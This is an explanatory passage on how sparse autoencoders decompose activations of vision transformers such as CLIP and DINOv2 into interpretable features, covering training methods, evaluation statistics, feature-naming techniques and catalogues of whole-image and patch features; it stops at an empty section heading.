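# What sparse dictionaries find inside CLIP and other vision transformers

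## Image encoders and the dictionaries trained on them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A search engine can compare these lists, a classifier can sort them, and some image generators use one as a description of what to draw. Two well-known encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and DINOv2, which Meta published in 2023. The versions discussed here are vision transformers. A single number in a list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a dog's ear or a snowy street.

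### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a design for processing text to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into squares P pixels on a side, which gives HW/P² patches. A 224-pixel square image with 14-pixel patches gives 16 rows of 16, or 256. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of 768 numbers in the "Base" size of model or 1,024 in "Large". The model adds position information to each vector to produce a patch token. It also puts a learned vector called the class token, which starts out identical for every image, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 257 tokens. Model names give the model size and patch size, so ViT-L/14 is a Large model with 14-pixel patches.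 ViT-B/32 is a Base model with 32-pixel patches, which give 49 patch tokens and a class token for the same image.

The tokens then pass through 12 layers (Base) or 24 (Large). Each layer has an attention step, in which every token can take in information from every other, and a step that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Halfway through the network, a patch token still corresponds to a position on the grid, but its vector also contains information from other parts of the image. In some large models, a few background patches become high-norm tokens, whose vectors have unusually large magnitude and hold information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) removed these by giving the model extra tokens, called registers. After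 the last layer, CLIP multiplies the class token by a matrix to produce the pooled embedding, a single vector that represents the whole image.

### Two ways of training an encoder

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item. A batch of 32,768 images and their texts allows about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs (how nearly their vectors point the same way) and lowers it for all the others. This favors encoding anything in an image that helps to tell one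 caption from another, and gives the encoder much less reason to keep detail that captions leave out. The similarity is computed only from the pooled embedding, so patch tokens affect it only through what the class token gathers from them, and training does not constrain what they contain after the last layer.

DINOv2 was trained without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) assembled 142 million images by starting from curated collections and retrieving similar pictures from the web. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. They receive different crops of the same image, and one loss trains the student to produce the same output from its class token as the teacher does. A second loss hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those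 positions. DINOv2's patch tokens are therefore trained directly, unlike CLIP's. The smaller DINOv2 models learned from a larger, finished one, using the patch loss without hiding any patches, according to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025).

Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so training on them limits what an encoder retains. By contrast, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found features for particular countries in CLIP but no comparable ones in DINOv2, and they credit language supervision. That is plausible, especially since DINOv2's curated sources included a large collection of landmark photographs. But the two encoders also differ in their training images and in whether patches have their own loss, so captions are only one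 possible cause of the differences between their dictionaries.

### Rewriting a vector as a few features

The method came to vision from work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. Recovering these directions therefore requires a dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions, and a training rule that keeps most entries at zero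 for any given input.

The version that Stevens and colleagues use for image encoders consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the activation vector of one token, and f is the list of n feature strengths. E and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

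*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) drops the penalty, leaving only the reconstruction error in the loss, and replaces ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each vector and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n vectors, so a crowded patch can use more than k features and a patch of plain sky can use fewer.

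For example, a dictionary might have four features with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0), zero offsets, and an encoder that scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation x. If x = (3, 5, 6), the scores are 3 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 for D. TopK with k = 2 keeps the two highest, C and D, so the reconstruction is 6 × C + 5.8 × D = (3.48, 4.64, 6). Subtracting this from x leaves an error of (−0.48, 0.36, 0), or a squared error of 0.36. L0, the number of active features, is 2 for this activation. A dictionary's L0 is the average of this number over many activations.

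The same four features also allow a perfect reconstruction:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | L0 | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at 6, D at 5.8 | (3.48, 4.64, 6) | 0.36 | 2 | 11.8 |
| A at 3, B at 5, C at 6 | (3, 5, 6) | 0 | 3 | 14 |

Under the penalised loss, the code with D has the lower loss when λ is above about 0.16, and the code with A and B does when λ is below that. If D meant "apple" and A and B meant "red" and "round", the two codes would give a person inspecting the dictionary different descriptions of the same vector. The penalty also makes training push strengths below their proper values. At λ = 0.2, for example, lowering C from 6 to 5.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but takes 0.02 off the penalty. Gao and colleagues list the absence of this shrinkage as one of the advantages of TopK.

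### How to read a dictionary's statistics

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the original vectors the reconstruction preserves. It is one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the original vectors from their mean. If the mean in the toy case were zero, the vector (3, 5, 6) would contribute 0.36 to the error and 70 to the total, for an explained variance of 99.5%.

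A high explained variance means little without L0, the average number of active features. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions, and some published vision dictionaries use even more. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, includes a ReLU dictionary for a middle layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 that explains 98% of the variance, but it uses an average of 2,068 active features to reconstruct vectors with 768 dimensions. *CFM* (2026), a concept model built on CLIP patch features, explains about 73% with an average of 12 active features per patch. Neither setting is wrong, but only CFM's active features are few enough for a person to read through for one patch.

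The meaning of "L0" also varies between papers. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses it for the share of features that are zero, so higher values in its tables mean greater sparsity. At the paper's headline sparsity of about 80%, a dictionary of 6,144 features would have about 1,200 active on an image.

A dead feature is one that never activates. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and Zaigrajew and colleagues if it is zero on every input in training or evaluation. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. To prevent this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both measures, 7% of the features in their largest dictionary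 were dead.

Under ReLU, a feature is dead if no input can raise its score above zero, and under TopK it is also dead if its score is never among the k highest for any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which all activation vectors share an offset much larger than the differences between them. TopK then selects the same k features for every image, so with k = 64 and 8,192 features, 99.2% are dead. Stevens and colleagues remove such an offset by subtracting the mean activation vector before training.

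### What a dictionary can contain

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the length of the vector. *CFM* goes from 512 numbers to 8,192 features, a factor of 16. Factors in the work on CLIP run from 8 to 64, and width is only one of the settings that vary:

| Study | Encoder | Vectors | Features | Sparsity rule | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues (*Prisma*) | CLIP B/32 | class, patch or all tokens, every layer | 49,152 | ReLU or TopK | ImageNet |
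| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP B/16, DINOv2 | patch tokens, one layer | 24,576 | ReLU | ImageNet |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP B/16, L/14 | pooled embeddings | 4,096 to 24,576 | ReLU, TopK, or several values of k at once | CC3M |

The encoder and layer determine what information a dictionary can find, and the token type determines how much of that information concerns one place in the image. A dictionary trained on pooled embeddings cannot show where in the image a feature applies, because it has one vector per image rather than one per patch. Training on all tokens together gives class tokens little weight, because in a 257-token model they make up only one in 257 training vectors.

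The choice of training images matters because a dictionary learns a feature only if it helps reconstruct the vectors seen in training. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained general dictionaries on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained separate ones on celebrity portraits and on birds against land or water backgrounds, to obtain more features relevant to tasks involving those images. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks the concept. The feature may not have helped reconstruct the training vectors, or the dictionary may have had too few entries to include it.

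### Finding out what a feature means

The loss does not measure whether people can understand the features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions, yet its features may not match human concepts. Further evidence is needed to establish what a feature means.

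Most studies begin with a feature's top-activating images, the ones in a dataset on which it is strongest, often with the responsible patches highlighted. This method is quick, and most features get their names from it, but it is ambiguous whenever two properties often appear together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of features that activate on nearly the same regions of the same photographs, where one tracks the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

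They also measured how much each kind of evidence helps. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given evidence about a feature and had to pick which of two similar new photographs activates it more. Guessing would score 50%. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on bird photographs, a written description of the feature gave 62.8% and the top images gave 66.3%. Adding images on which the feature is weak raised this to 73.0%, and also adding pictures reconstructed after turning the feature down and up raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, however, adding the reconstructions lowered the score slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The weakly activating images gave the largest gain and are easier to produce than the reconstructions, so it is odd that galleries of top images so often omit them.

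Researchers can count feature activations without judging what the features mean. They record how many features are active on each token, or how often one feature fires across a dataset, and compare the counts. To compare layers, they train a separate dictionary at each depth, but the training settings can also affect the counts. In the *Prisma* release, the patch dictionary for the second-to-last layer averages 89 active features and the one for the last layer averages 829. The sparsity penalty was more than 300 times as heavy for the second-to-last layer, so the gap can't be taken as a property of CLIP.

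Changing the input tests an interpretation of a feature more directly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) enlarge an image slightly and take two crops, the second shifted one patch down and one patch to the right. With 14-pixel patches on a 16 × 16 grid, the crops share 225 patches that are identical pixel for pixel. If a feature activates on different shared patches in the two crops, the cause must be the patches' new positions or surroundings, since their content has not changed.

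Ablation sets a feature to zero inside the model and measures how the output changes. Stevens and colleagues then add back the original reconstruction error, so that the dictionary's inaccuracy is not mistaken for an effect of the feature. In the toy case, removing D leaves (0, 0, 6), and restoring the error of (−0.48, 0.36, 0) gives (−0.48, 0.36, 6), which is passed to the rest of the network in place of x. If a bird classifier then gives a different answer, the direction affects that classifier's output. As Gu and colleagues point out, the change alone does not show which visual property the direction represents, so researchers still need another way to name the feature.

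Researchers can score features against existing labels instead of naming the features themselves. Some datasets come with human annotations, such as the parts and colours of each bird, and a researcher can check whether a feature is active where a label applies and inactive elsewhere. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) takes this approach. Its limitation is that a feature for a property nobody has labelled will score badly. Explained variance and L0 are no substitute for this kind of scoring. Chiaburu and colleagues compared such standard measures with an interpretability score that they had validated in a user study, and found that the measures correlated neither with that score nor with one another.

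## Whole-image features: objects, scenes, styles, places and eras

Features of the class token or the pooled embedding apply to the whole image. Researchers have found features whose top-activating images share an object, such as a dog or a mushroom, and others whose images share a country, decade, film franchise, number of people or fault in the photograph.

### Two early catalogues

In 2024 Hugo Fry trained a dictionary on the class token from a late layer of CLIP ViT-L, using ImageNet photographs. The dictionary had 65,536 features, or 64 for each dimension of the token's vector, though most of them hardly ever fired. An average of 26 features were active per image, and the reconstruction explained 86% of the variance.

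Fry published a selection of features with the 16 top-activating images for each. Several features grouped pictures by country. The images for France included the national football team's kit and a French Dassault Rafale fighter jet, and those for Turkey included a yellow Turkish school bus. Two features grouped pictures by period, one for the 1950s and one for the World War I era. The World War I images included a biplane and the ocean liner *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*. Other features responded to Disney, Harry Potter and Doctor Who, and the Doctor Who feature responded to a penguin wearing the scarf of Tom Baker's Doctor. There were also features for rain, taxidermy, museum exhibits, mothers with their young, animals eating other animals, and repeated identical animals or people. One feature responded to pixelation and another to chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can leave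 around edges.

The France feature responds to both a football shirt and a fighter jet, which look nothing alike, so nationality explains it better than any shared colour or shape. ImageNet has no label for France, and dictionary training doesn't use labels. The grouping probably comes from the captions CLIP was trained on, which would fit with Stevens and colleagues not finding comparable country features in DINOv2. Fry also ranked images for individual neurons inside the network and found that each neuron typically mixed three or four unrelated subjects.

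Hand-picked features can make a dictionary look better than it is. One check is a game in Fry's web app that shows players the features active on a hidden image and asks them to guess what the image contains. The game doesn't filter out dull or confusing features, so a correct guess means that at least some of the strong features on an ordinary image are readable. However, the game doesn't produce a success rate, and one clear feature may be enough for a player to guess correctly.

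Fry also generated images that strongly activate individual features. The image for the tennis feature contained rackets, balls and wristbands. The other examples were for Border Terriers, mushrooms and birds on branches. This check supports the interpretations of the object features, but it did not test the country or decade features.

One of Fry's measurements suggests how much the catalogue depends on the images used to train the dictionary. When Fry replaced the original class-token vector with its reconstruction, CLIP became better at matching ImageNet photographs to texts of the form "A photo of a {label}". A likely reason is that the dictionary keeps the directions in which ImageNet photographs differ and discards others that CLIP needs for other images from the web.

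Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained a dictionary on the pooled embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images from a larger, open-source CLIP model. The dictionary had 163,840 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, but only 35% of the features, about 58,000, were alive. These included dog breeds, times of day, emotions, political activity, human relationships, injury, nudity and stylistic effects. Some responded to quantity, such as two or three of something, regardless of the object. Many of the most active features tracked image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light or shadow, while recognisable subjects ranked lower.

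Daujotas tested features by changing them in the embedding of a standard template picture. Each test set one feature to 7.5 times its highest value in the dataset and passed the result to Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. Raising a feature that means "three of something", for example, should produce a picture of three things. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen pictures clearly showed the intended change. The rater also approved 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels, which Google's Gemini model had written from the top images and the generated pictures. These figures are better evidence than a gallery because they come from random samples, but they rest on one person's judgement, and an activation of 7.5 times the maximum never occurs in a real photograph.

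The dictionary is also far from sparse. Daujotas reported an explained variance of 88% but no L0, the number of features active per image. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) later found more than 10,000 active features per ImageNet image, too many to store and count exactly. With that many active, the explained variance is weak evidence for the features, and the evidence for them is the generated pictures.

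### Naming features with CLIP's text encoder

Looking through images by hand is slow when a dictionary has thousands of features. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, automated the naming by using the fact that CLIP embeds text in the same space as images. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a dictionary on the pooled embeddings of images. They used CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and ignored the captions.
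2. Take the direction p of one feature. It has as many numbers as a CLIP text embedding.
3. Run a vocabulary V, here the 20,000 most frequent English words, through CLIP's text encoder T to get one vector T(v) for each word v.
4. Give the feature the word whose vector points most nearly the same way:

name = the word v in V with the highest cos(p, T(v))

The reasoning is that the decoder would output p, apart from any offset, if only this feature were active. So p should resemble the embedding of an image that contains only one concept, and CLIP's training places an image close to text that describes it.

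Rao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a CLIP model whose image encoder was a convolutional network, ResNet-50, but they also applied their method to two vision transformers. In ViT-B/16, a feature automatically named "autumn" responded to coloured trees, fallen leaves and pumpkins. The "tower" feature responded to lighthouses, skyscrapers, rockets and water towers, and the "pupil" feature responded to the eyes of people, other mammals and insects, as well as an ophthalmologist's office. ViT-L/14 had a feature for aerial views and another for conversation, which responded to people facing each other and also to phones and megaphones.

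Another ViT-L/14 feature was named "bros". It responded to two people together, but also to two dogs, two rats or two cats, so "pair" would be a better description. The method always picks the nearest word in its vocabulary, even when the match is poor. Rao and colleagues showed how much the names depend on that vocabulary. Two features were both named "bridges", but after they added more specific terms, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding kind, and someone reading only the names would have thought the features were about places.

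They also asked people to judge the names, using the ResNet-50 dictionary of 8,192 features. For each of 15 features, 22 participants saw 12 top-activating images from three datasets, then rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the word described it. The features scored higher than individual CLIP neurons. Features with a lower cosine similarity to their word were rated less consistent, and the least aligned group scored poorly. A low cosine can therefore be a sign that a feature has no clear meaning, or that the vocabulary lacks a word for it.

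Fry spent less than a day on a similar attempt, using CLIP's text encoder to compare class-token features with the ImageNet labels, and reported that it did not work at all. Comparing the decoder directions themselves, with and without shifting them by the decoder's offset, worked no better.

The most important difference is probably where the vectors come from. CLIP's training directly aligns the pooled embedding with text, but Fry's directions lie in the residual stream, before the network has finished processing the class token. In ViT-L/14 the class token has 1,024 numbers and a text embedding has 768, so each direction must go through the network's final steps before it can be compared with text. Those steps are designed for complete activation vectors and may not give a sensible result for a single direction. The vocabularies also differed, because Fry looked for explanations among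 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of which fits France, the 1950s or chromatic aberration. Rao and colleagues also chose their published examples from features with a high cosine, and many of their other features had no good name either. Trying the 20,000-word vocabulary on Fry's dictionary would help to separate these explanations.

### How many features pass a naming test

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same naming method on pooled embeddings but accepted only names that met set criteria. In their main test, the cosine between a feature and its word had to exceed 0.42, and the best word had to match at least twice as well as the second best. Each feature could also keep only one word. In one ViT-L/14 dictionary, trained with several values of k at once, 140 of the 6,144 features (about 2.3%) met the criteria.

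The features whose names passed include "smile", with a cosine of 0.59, and "trio", with 0.61, which responds to groups of three. Others are "heart", "ireland", "germany" and "light", which responds to lights in darkness. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked the names against captions as well as images. The captions that most strongly activate "smile" nearly all mention smiling, and one of those for "trio" describes a family of three on holiday. A name can pass and still be slightly inaccurate, as with "alcoholic", a feature that responds most strongly to captions about beer and bottles.

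They also intervened on some of the named features. Raising "germany" in the embedding of an image of an Irish police vehicle changed the second-closest match in an image search to a German police vehicle. For a classifier trained to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits, raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female.

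The figure of 140 is not a reliable count of meaningful features. The vocabulary consists of frequent words from web captions and includes near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a clear feature for blue could match two of them almost equally well and fail the second condition. Features that need a phrase, such as "animals eating other animals", have no single word to match. The 0.42 threshold also depends on how the cosines are calculated. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the dictionary's offset from the text embeddings, the highest cosines dropped to between 0.15 and 0.2, although more than 95% of words kept the same best feature.

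The training rule matters even more than these details. Among dictionaries of the same width trained on the same CLIP model, the number of passing features ranged from 8 (ReLU with the lightest sparsity penalty) to 238 (TopK with k = 64). The dictionary with 140 passing features had 121 after it was widened to 24,576 features in total.

### Features for images, text or both

CLIP places images and captions in one space, so one might expect a single "baseball" feature to activate on both a photograph of a game and the word. In most dictionaries trained on that space after CLIP itself, this does not happen. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on image and caption embeddings from CLIP and three other models. They gave each feature a modality score:

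modality score = (mean strength on images) / (mean strength on images + mean strength on text)

A score of 1 means the feature activates only on images, 0 only on text, and 0.5 equally on both. In all four models the scores clustered near 0 and 1, especially for the features that contributed most to reconstruction. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls the same pattern a "split dictionary".

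One cause is that CLIP represents the same concept by different directions in images and in text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate dictionaries on images and on text, then paired features that tended to activate together on matching images and captions. The two baseball features had a cosine of only 0.58, and the two for policeman 0.50. A large enough shared dictionary can reconstruct both vectors more accurately by giving each direction its own feature. The difference in directions also limits the use of text to name image features, because the right word may have a cosine well below 1 with the feature, as "smile" and "trio" did.

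Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that activate almost entirely on images or almost entirely on text, even though their directions barely distinguish the two. The sparsity rule can produce this pattern. Suppose a dog feature scores 2.0 on a photograph of a dog and 1.8 on its caption, and TopK's cut-off is 1.9 for both. The feature is then active for the photograph and zero for the caption. A feature that never activates on text may therefore still represent something that CLIP also encodes from text.

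Qin and colleagues made CLIP's own output sparse during training instead of learning a separate dictionary. They widened the final embedding of a ViT-L/14 model from 768 numbers to 55,296 and added a ReLU to keep every entry non-negative. They then trained the model on 2.2 billion image–text pairs with the usual CLIP loss, which pushes mismatched pairs apart. This favours having few active features, because two non-negative vectors have a cosine of zero only if they share no active feature. In the sparser of their two models, 0.47% of features were active on average.

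Most of that model's features responded to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues could name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activated it most. Their examples include features for dogs, cats, the footballers David Beckham and Lionel Messi, and a mixture of dog roses and rose hips. A "British" feature responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activated it most strongly were mainly city names. The words and images did not always match. For one feature, the top word was "conjunctivitis", but the images also included eye make-up.

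A feature's meaning can change during training. In copies of the model saved at different stages, the Beckham feature responded first to "goatee", then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and later to Beckham. After 1% of training, most features already responded to both images and text, so the shared features did not come from a late merger of separate image and text features.

The sparser model was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as an ordinary model trained for comparison, scoring 77.0% against 78.0% without task-specific training. The gap was wider for finding the right caption for an image, where the sparser model was correct on the first attempt 57.0% of the time and the ordinary model 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse features concentrate on the main subject, whereas captions often mention several things. They also caution that findings from these models do not carry over directly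 to ordinary CLIP. Their result shows that a CLIP-style model can have mostly shared features, but not how much of the split in other dictionaries comes from CLIP and how much from the dictionary method.

The "smile" feature of Zaigrajew and colleagues responds to both pictures and captions, but it may not be a true counterexample. They subtracted separate averages from image and text embeddings, which removes part of the difference between the two. They also selected named features for closeness to a text embedding, which would favour features that respond to both.

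### The catalogues compared

The table sorts examples from five catalogues by kind of content. Each study published only a selection of its features, so a dictionary may contain features of a given kind even if that cell is empty.

| Content | Fry | Daujotas | Rao and colleagues | Zaigrajew and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals | mushrooms, Border Terriers, taxidermy | golden retrievers, American robins | towers, doors | hearts, alcoholic drinks | dogs, cats, dog roses |
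| Scenes and lighting | rain, museum exhibits | times of day | autumn, aerial views | lights in darkness | |
| Places | France, Turkey, Italy | | Alps, Gibraltar | Ireland, Germany | Britain |
| Eras | World War I, 1950s | | | | |
| Famous people and fiction | Disney, Harry Potter, Doctor Who | | | | David Beckham, Lionel Messi |
| Colour and style | | stylistic effects | maroon | simple colours | |
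| Image quality | pixelation, chromatic aberration | borders, compression artefacts | | | |
| Number | repeated identical animals or people | two or three of something | pairs | groups of three | |
| Actions, relationships and emotions | animals eating animals, mothers with young | being held, emotions | dining, conversation | smiling, running | |

Features for number are among the best supported, because they appear in four catalogues from different dictionaries and, in Daujotas's case, in generated pictures too. Features for places also recur, although the names from Rao and colleagues are less reliable given the case of Prague and Lisbon. Features for eras appear only in Fry's catalogue.

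### What top-activating images leave out

The top 16 images out of more than a million show a feature only at its strongest. To include weaker activations, Qin and colleagues used a measure called Clarity. It is the average cosine similarity between the OpenAI CLIP embeddings of all images that activate a feature above a very low threshold, averaged over features. On 800,000 web images, the baseline for the dataset was 0.422. Daujotas's dictionary scored 0.450, a *Prisma* class-token dictionary 0.509, and the sparser of Qin and colleagues' own models 0.557. The images that activate a typical Daujotas feature are therefore only slightly more alike than images in the dataset generally, even though many of the features look clear from their strongest images. Clarity weights faint and strong activations equally, which penalizes a dictionary with more than 10,000 features active per image. Still,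 a name taken from the top images may describe only a small part of what activates a feature.

A feature also has top-ranked images in a dataset where nothing fits it. Rao and colleagues looked for the "tower" feature's strongest images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes and no towers, and got front views of an ostrich's head and an aeroplane. They regard these as reasonable approximations, since both look somewhat like towers. Without the other datasets, though, a person would have struggled to identify the feature as "tower" from these images.

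Top images also don't show when a feature activates without the thing it is named after. In the ResNet-50 version, "plane" was active on an indoor bus station that the classifier mistook for an airport terminal, and "canoeing" was active on a lagoon with no canoe. This could happen even if the strongest images for "plane" all contained planes. Finding such cases requires checking whether the feature stays at zero on images without planes.

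It is especially hard to identify what an era feature tracks from example photographs. A photograph from the 1950s has the cars and clothes of the period, but often also film grain and faded colours, so 16 such photographs would not show which of these the feature tracks. Testing the feature on a modern photograph printed in the old style, or an old one restored and recoloured, would help. Patch features have a location, so they could also show whether the feature was responding to a car or to the grain across the whole picture.

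## Patch features: parts, textures, borders and depth cues

A dictionary trained on patch tokens gives each feature a strength at every square of the image grid. Researchers can shade the squares where a feature is active, which often narrows down its meaning. For example, two features might respond most strongly to the same photographs of dogs, but one is active on the whole animal and the other only on its nose.

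### How PatchSAE turns activations into maps

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary called PatchSAE on CLIP ViT-B/16, using ImageNet photographs. CLIP's image encoder produces 14 × 14 patch tokens and a class token for each image. They trained PatchSAE on all 197 vectors from the output of the 11th of the 12 layers. It has 49,152 features and uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

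To show where a feature is active in a picture, Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the feature's strength there. Patches where the feature is inactive turn black, and the others stay visible in proportion to its strength.

To describe a whole image or a group of images, they count patches instead. If h is the strength of one feature on one patch and τ is a small positive threshold, the scores for that feature are:

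patch score = 1 if h > τ, otherwise 0

image score = sum of the patch scores in the image

class score = sum of the image scores for all images of the class

dataset score = sum of the image scores for all images in the dataset

These scores count the patches where a feature is above the threshold, regardless of how strong it is. If a "grass" feature is barely above the threshold on 120 patches and a "nose" feature is very strong on 2, their image scores are 120 and 2. Over a class of 100 images, a nose that covers 2 patches in every image scores 200, while grass that covers 120 patches in only 10 images scores 1,200. A list of the top features for a class can therefore leave out small parts, even if CLIP detects them in every image. Lim and colleagues also choose a feature's example images by its activation over the whole image, which favours images where it covers a large area.

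To find features worth looking at, they record how often each one is active, its mean strength when active, and its label entropy. For the entropy, they add up the feature's strength on the example images from each ImageNet class, then convert the totals into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to one:

label entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the example images belong to one class, and about 2.8 (with natural logarithms) if the strength is spread evenly over 16 classes. Among the readable features, low-entropy ones tended to represent something specific, such as a single class, while high-entropy ones tended to represent a shared style. Many features that were rare, weak and high in entropy had no clear meaning.

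Body parts do not fit this scheme well. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so a feature for dogs' noses could have high entropy despite its clear meaning. Lim and colleagues also record the standard deviation of the class labels, which should help because ImageNet numbers related classes close together. A feature spread over many dog breeds would have a much lower standard deviation than one spread over unrelated classes.

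### Parts, colours and markings in CLIP

PatchSAE has a feature that is active on patches showing a dog's nose. Other features respond to yellow flowers and to dogs with black, white and brown coats. Lim and colleagues compared two pictures of hens that differed in style and background. A hen feature was active on the bird in both pictures, while features for yellow and for netting were each active in only one. They looked at the ten highest-scoring features for each picture and displayed three that they could interpret, so the comparison does not show how many of the ten could be interpreted.

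On datasets other than ImageNet, a feature's top images still usually show its concept if the dataset contains it. Otherwise, the feature's mean activation is low or the top images make no sense. Low activation is a useful warning in cases like the "tower" feature of Rao and colleagues, where the top images alone could mislead.

Stevens and colleagues start from a picture instead of a feature. A person marks some patches, such as the wing of a blue jay, and the software adds up each feature's strength over those patches. It then shows example images for the strongest features. In this way they found CLIP features for feathers of particular colours and for the black "necklace" on a Canada warbler's chest. They then suppressed each feature and checked the answer of a classifier trained to tell 200 bird species apart:

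| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

In each case, the new prediction is a similar bird without the suppressed marking. This is better evidence of what the features mean than example images alone, but the four cases were selected. A bird classifier's second choice is also likely to be a similar species, whatever caused the change. Suppressing an unrelated feature of about the same strength would show how much of the pattern comes from the colour or marking.

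*CFM*, the concept model built on CLIP patch features, adds a way to find which features are parts of others. It uses patches from CLIP's final layer and first smooths them so that patches showing similar things have similar vectors. For two features u and v, it then calculates:

C(u, v) = (total strength of v on patches where u is also active) / (total strength of v on all patches)

Suppose "turtle shell" has a total strength of 50, of which 48 falls on patches where "turtle" is active, so C(turtle, shell) is 0.96. If "turtle" has a total strength of 200, of which 45 falls on patches where "turtle shell" is active, C(shell, turtle) is 0.225. With a threshold of 0.9, "turtle" becomes the parent of "turtle shell".

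Calculating this over whole images might make "field" a parent of "cow", because cows and fields often appear in the same photographs. Using patches helps avoid this, since the two features are usually active on different patches. However, the method cannot tell a part from a kind. "Leatherback turtle" would become a child of "turtle" just as a part of a turtle would, because both are active almost only where "turtle" is. GPT-5.5, a language model, judged the direction of the relationship to be correct for 79.8% of the pairs whose features were clear and in fact related.

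PatchSAE and the CLIP dictionary of Stevens and colleagues were both trained on the second-to-last layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and described a progression from low-level patterns to high-level meanings, with some features specialised for curves. A dictionary trained on an earlier layer would therefore probably contain a different mix of features.

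### Brazil, crashes and the role of captions

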